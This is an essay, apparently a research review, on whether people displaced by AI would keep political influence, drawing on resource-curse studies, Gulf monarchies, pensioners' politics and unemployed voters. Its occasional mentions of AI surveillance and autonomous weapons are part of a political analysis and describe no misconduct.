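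Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about a human elite, though he presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme. A feudal lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, so he lived among people he owed something to. A rich family with robots could grow its own food and make its own clothes. It would hire nobody and buy little, leaving the government few wages or sales to tax. Carvalho expects such families to stop feeling part of the same society as everyone else and to see no reason to support a basic income. Drago and Laine are somewhat more hopeful. They think a well-governed democracy could escape, as Norway did when it found oil, but that few countries are governed so well.

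Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripts with rifles. They had been Japan's most honored class for centuries, so they are a good test of what honor is worth by itself. In the 1870s a new government introduced conscription, ended their hereditary stipends and banned them from wearing swords in public. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. But many former samurai did well as officials, policemen and teachers, because the government needed educated people.

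### Whether rulers share power with people they need

Labor gives people leverage only if they can withhold it, so the pessimists' premise that people have power when their work is needed is too simple as history. Rulers have often needed people's work without giving them any power. Planters in the American South depended on slaves, who had no vote and could be whipped for refusing to work. After the Black Death, workers were scarce across much of Europe, but serfdom faded in England, while lords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it.

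Better evidence supports the idea that rulers share power because they fear unrest. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighboring countries. Fear may also have been as important as economics in leading governments to expand schooling. Agustina Paglayan found in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, hoping to teach obedience. But AI could weaken the threat of unrest too. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after protests, and that these purchases reduce later unrest.

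Some people gained the vote with little ability to threaten those in power. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893, and Swiss men voted in a 1971 referendum to extend it to women. Dawn Teele argued in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced close competition and expected to win women's votes. Women did a great deal of work, but they generally did not win the vote by refusing to work. Competition between parties might protect people without jobs in the same way, as long as elections decide who governs.

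*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, is also pessimistic, but it acknowledges that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. It also suggests that the leverage ordinary people have had since industrialization is historically unusual. Both points seem right, and they make it hard to say how much of today's democracy would survive without that leverage.

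### What oil did to governments

Oil states allow a closer test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing anyone's work. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that oil helps dictatorships last. It cited a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

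The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can buy support and keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax demand less. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested part of this explanation. Villagers who received a "taxation" treatment monitored public officials more closely, while those who received a "windfall" treatment did not.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. In many of their tests, the countries became more democratic.

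Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed these data and found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often as the larger producers. They think the change happened because governments seized control in the 1970s of oil profits that foreign companies had been keeping. If they are right, it matters a good deal who collects the profits from AI. Private companies collect them at present, and a government would have to tax those companies to become a rentier state.

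Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree on whether a political resource curse exists, though they find substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian rule. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that promoted democracy.

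Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only poor democracies or those with weak institutions. Local windfalls seem to help politicians stay in office. In Brazil, towns that received extra federal money re-elected their mayors more often, although the candidates were less educated. Drago and Laine report that *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that oil had not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which began pumping it in 2019.

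This research gives better grounds for expecting AI to keep dictators in power than for expecting it to destroy democracies. But it does not include a democracy that could function without its people's work and taxes. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, but Norwegians still work, pay taxes and can strike. The closest cases of states that don't need their citizens' labor are the monarchies of the Persian Gulf, where foreigners do much of the work.

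### Citizens of the Gulf monarchies

Citizens make up about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and about a third in Kuwait. Most employed citizens have worked for the government. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reports that in 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of working citizens in most Gulf states, and 90% in the Emirates. Government jobs paid better, so many young citizens preferred waiting for one to taking a private job.

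Citizens also rank above the migrants who build their towers and clean their houses. Under the sponsorship system known as kafala, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on an employer, although several governments have loosened the rules. A citizen has this rank from birth, whatever he does for a living, and strangers can often recognize it from his clothes. This suggests that a society can give a whole group secure standing without relying on their work, but it does so by placing a larger group beneath them. In an AI economy, machines would do the migrants' work, and few people would gain a sense of status from ranking above machines.

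High standing has brought Gulf citizens little formal power. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature. Qatar held its first election for most of the seats on its legislative council in 2021, and ended such elections after a referendum in 2024. Kuwait's parliament could force ministers from office until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Since then, Kuwait's government has also taken citizenship, and the standing that comes with it, from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis.

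Workers also can't easily pressure these governments by withholding their labor. The migrants could shut down the economy, but they have few political rights, and the authorities can deport them for striking. The citizens have more rights, but many hold jobs whose loss would barely affect the economy.

Citizens do have some influence, because rulers fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending, including housing and government jobs. In 2016 the government cut public employees' allowances, and it restored them the next year after widespread grumbling. But according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Gulf governments often responded with repression when people objected to subsidy cuts after oil prices fell.

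Drago and Laine draw on Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had about $8,000 a year per person in resource income, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity largely to the threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion when he took power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

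Most of the ruling families in these monarchies were in power long before oil, usually with British protection. Ordinary pearl divers, many of them deep in debt to their captains, had little say in politics, but the merchants had more. Jill Crystal recounts in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that when Kuwait's ruler raised taxes around 1909, leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain, and he had to plead with them to return. Cultured pearls from Japan later ruined much of their trade. In 1938 Kuwaiti merchants set up an elected council that tried to take control of the oil revenue, and the emir dissolved it within months. After that, oil let the ruling family make the merchants rich in return for staying out of politics, so the merchants lost political power that most Kuwaitis had little of to begin with.

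Oil may even explain why some of these states exist. David Waldner and Benjamin Smith argue that scholars have overlooked this kind of survivorship bias, according to the University of Virginia's *Prof. Waldner Publishes in PoP*. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* makes a similar argument about Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate that stayed out of Malaysia in 1963 and remained under British protection. If oil and foreign protection preserved small monarchies that larger neighbors would otherwise have absorbed, the link between oil and autocracy is weaker evidence of how a new source of income would affect an established state.

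Kuwait also shows that rentier states can differ in how strong their parliaments are. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb traced Kuwait's unusually strong parliament to the years around independence in 1961, when Iraq claimed the country and the ruling family needed its citizens' support. The Emirates, where rulers faced no such threat, never had a comparable parliament. Kuwait's parliament lasted, with interruptions, long after the crisis that produced it, but it could not prevent its own suspension.

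### Why politicians fear pensioners

Retired people in rich democracies also do little paid work and live largely on government money, yet politicians are afraid of them. Social Security, the American public pension, cost about $1.6 trillion in 2025, more than a fifth of federal spending. In Census Bureau surveys, about 75% of American citizens aged 65 and over said they had voted in 2024, compared with 48% of those under 25. In nearly every year since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest, but they froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020.

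Andrea Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans took less part in politics than younger adults in the early 1950s, but became more active as their pensions grew. Larger pensions let more of them retire, which gave them time for politics, and they all had a stake in the same program. Politicians and organizations such as AARP, which now has tens of millions of older members, had good reason to contact them. Campbell also found that poorer retirees, who depended most on Social Security, were especially active in defending it, although poor people usually take less part in politics than rich ones.

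Older people became better educated over the same period, which explains some of the change. But they also wrote to Congress in much larger numbers when politicians threatened their benefits. In 1989 retirees in Chicago blocked the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful congressman, to protest a new charge for Medicare, their public health insurance. Congress repealed the charge within months.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep or even gain political influence after they stop working. Their example also shows that depending on government money can make people more politically active, which counts against the fear that a basic income would make them submissive. However, pensioners have several advantages over the unemployed.

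Social Security recipients can say they earned the money. President Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay into the program so that, as he put it, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." Their benefits are less secure legally than they may think, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that paying in does not give workers a property right to them. Politicians leave the program alone mainly because they are afraid of the voters.

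Pensioners also have allies who work. Cutting pensions would leave many working people to support their parents, and most workers expect to retire, while few expect to become unemployed. Unemployed people are also harder to organize because most of them hope to find work and leave the group.

The way a program treats people affects their politics too. For *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), Joe Soss interviewed Americans who received either disability insurance or cash welfare for poor families. Welfare recipients had to answer to caseworkers who had a lot of power over them, and many concluded that making demands of any part of the government was pointless. They were less politically active than people on disability insurance. A basic income without caseworkers should discourage political participation less.

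Even pensioners sometimes lose benefits. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly during the debt crisis that began in 2009. Britain's government took a winter heating payment away from most pensioners in 2024, but restored it to most of them the next year after an outcry.

People displaced by AI would start with some of the advantages pensioners have. The first generation could say they had paid taxes for decades, and every voter would have a stake in a basic income. But their grandchildren could not claim to have earned that income by working, and would have few working relatives to strike or pay taxes on their behalf.

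### How people without jobs vote

Unemployed people are less likely to vote than people with jobs. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2020), Erdem Aytaç, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found that being out of work reduced Americans' turnout most when unemployment was low. Challengers blame the government when unemployment is high, and unemployed people get angry and vote. When it is low, candidates ignore the subject, and people without jobs tend to blame themselves. This suggests that mass displacement would reduce turnout among people without work less than losing a job does now. The risk of losing political influence may be greater in the early years, when few people are out of work and politicians can overlook them.

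Unemployment may have the most lasting political effects on young people. Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff found in *Off to a Bad Start* (2017) that unemployment held back young German adults' interest in politics but hardly changed older people's. If Honneth is right that people learn to make decisions together at work, graduates who can't find jobs would also miss that practice.

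The unemployed have occasionally forced a government to give way. In early 1935 Britain introduced new relief rates that cut many families' payments. Huge crowds marched in South Wales and elsewhere, and within weeks the government suspended the cuts. The marchers could not strike because they had no jobs, but they could vote, and many came from mining towns with strong unions and chapels.

People who feel they have lost standing may also turn against the established parties. In *The Politics of Social Status* (2017), Noam Gidron and Peter Hall used surveys from 20 rich democracies and found that people who placed themselves lower on a social ladder were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, men without a college education had slipped down the ladder relative to other people since 1987. Gidron and Hall later found, in *Populism as a Problem of Social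 Integration* (2020), that people who felt pushed to the margins of society were more likely to support radical parties of the left or right, or not to vote. These are correlations, and anger about politics may itself lead people to rate their own standing lower.

Job losses can change election results. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, cites estimates that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the American president's party by about one point. A two-point rise would have changed the result in 2024. People who keep their jobs also change their votes, because they judge the economy partly by what happens to friends and neighbors. But these estimates come from ordinary recessions, and nobody knows how people would vote if jobs disappeared while the economy boomed.

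Bringing down a government also does not guarantee that the next one will restore what people have lost. Some populist leaders, such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary, have used their victories to weaken the courts and news media that help voters hold a government to account.

### What might protect influence

People without jobs can still vote, which is the simplest protection for their political influence. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy collapsed between 1950 and 1990 in a country with a higher per capita income than Argentina's in 1975. If wealth protects democracy, AI could make it safer by making countries richer. But in those countries the voters were also the workforce, and rich oil states show that wealth alone does not produce democracy.

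A vote protects people only if the government obeys the result. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik estimated in *Democracy in America?* (2020) that only about 3.5% of American voters would abandon their preferred candidate if that candidate behaved undemocratically. In the past, a leader who ignored an election also had to persuade soldiers and officials to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that give up its advantages may fall behind those that don't.

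People might also own the machines. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they would have incomes that did not depend on the government's goodwill, and the government would again get part of its revenue by taxing its citizens. Taxes on this income would give citizens less leverage than taxes on work do, because workers can stop working, but the machines would keep running and the government could collect its tax from the companies even if the shareholders opposed the government.

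How people hold their shares would matter too. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999 the state proposed spending some of the fund's earnings on the state government, and voters rejected the plan by about five to one. But in 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that he could. A government would find it harder to cut privately owned shares, but people could lose them more easily. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many poor people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich.

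Organizations can last after their members lose the bargaining power they had as workers. In Italy, pensioners make up about half the members of the largest union federation, which still bargains with the government on their behalf. In Sweden and Denmark, union-linked funds have long paid unemployment benefits, so workers have a reason to stay in touch with a union after losing their jobs. Such groups already have members, money and experienced leaders, while newly displaced people would have to start from scratch. But Italian and Swedish unions also have many members who can still strike, and no union has yet had to survive without such members.

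People have the most political leverage before AI displaces them, but that is also when they feel the least need to use it. Free Systems notes that AI was not among the 20 issues that mattered most to Americans in early 2026, and it expects a real backlash only after unemployment has risen sharply. AI companies have offered plans for sharing the wealth, but Free Systems doubts that these would last, because people have usually had to force the powerful to accept such bargains. The companies' influence may also grow in the meantime. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's demand for computing power has concentrated capital and given the technology industry more reason to shape regulation in its favor. People who wait until they have lost their jobs may then have much less bargaining power.

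### When standing turns into influence

Fame can bring political power where elections decide who governs. George Weah, named the world's best soccer player in 1995, became president of Liberia in 2018. Garry Kasparov was just as famous for chess, but when he tried to run for president of Russia in 2007, his supporters could not rent a hall for the meeting the law required, and he withdrew. Weah could turn the respect he had earned in soccer into power because he was able to run in Liberia's election and officials counted the votes.

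Weah also needed a party, and most people with social standing need an organization to turn it into political influence. Haredi rabbis can bargain with prime ministers because their followers vote as they ask. American veterans of the First World War had the nation's gratitude, but when thousands camped in Washington in 1932 to demand early payment of a bonus, the army drove them out. Veterans' groups with members in almost every congressional district kept pressing for the payment, and in 1936 Congress approved it over the president's veto. By contrast, a respected mother or a leading Wikipedia editor has no bloc of votes to offer, although both could organize with others like them.

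Social standing can also influence the people who carry out a ruler's orders. In February 1986, after Ferdinand Marcos tried to steal an election in the Philippines, part of the army rebelled. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, asked people over the radio to protect the rebels. Crowds filled the road between the two sides, nuns knelt in front of the tanks, and the soldiers would not attack. Marcos fled within days. The cardinal's influence came largely from soldiers' and civilians' respect for the Church. That respect would have mattered much less if the tanks had driven themselves, unless their designers had built them to refuse an unlawful order.
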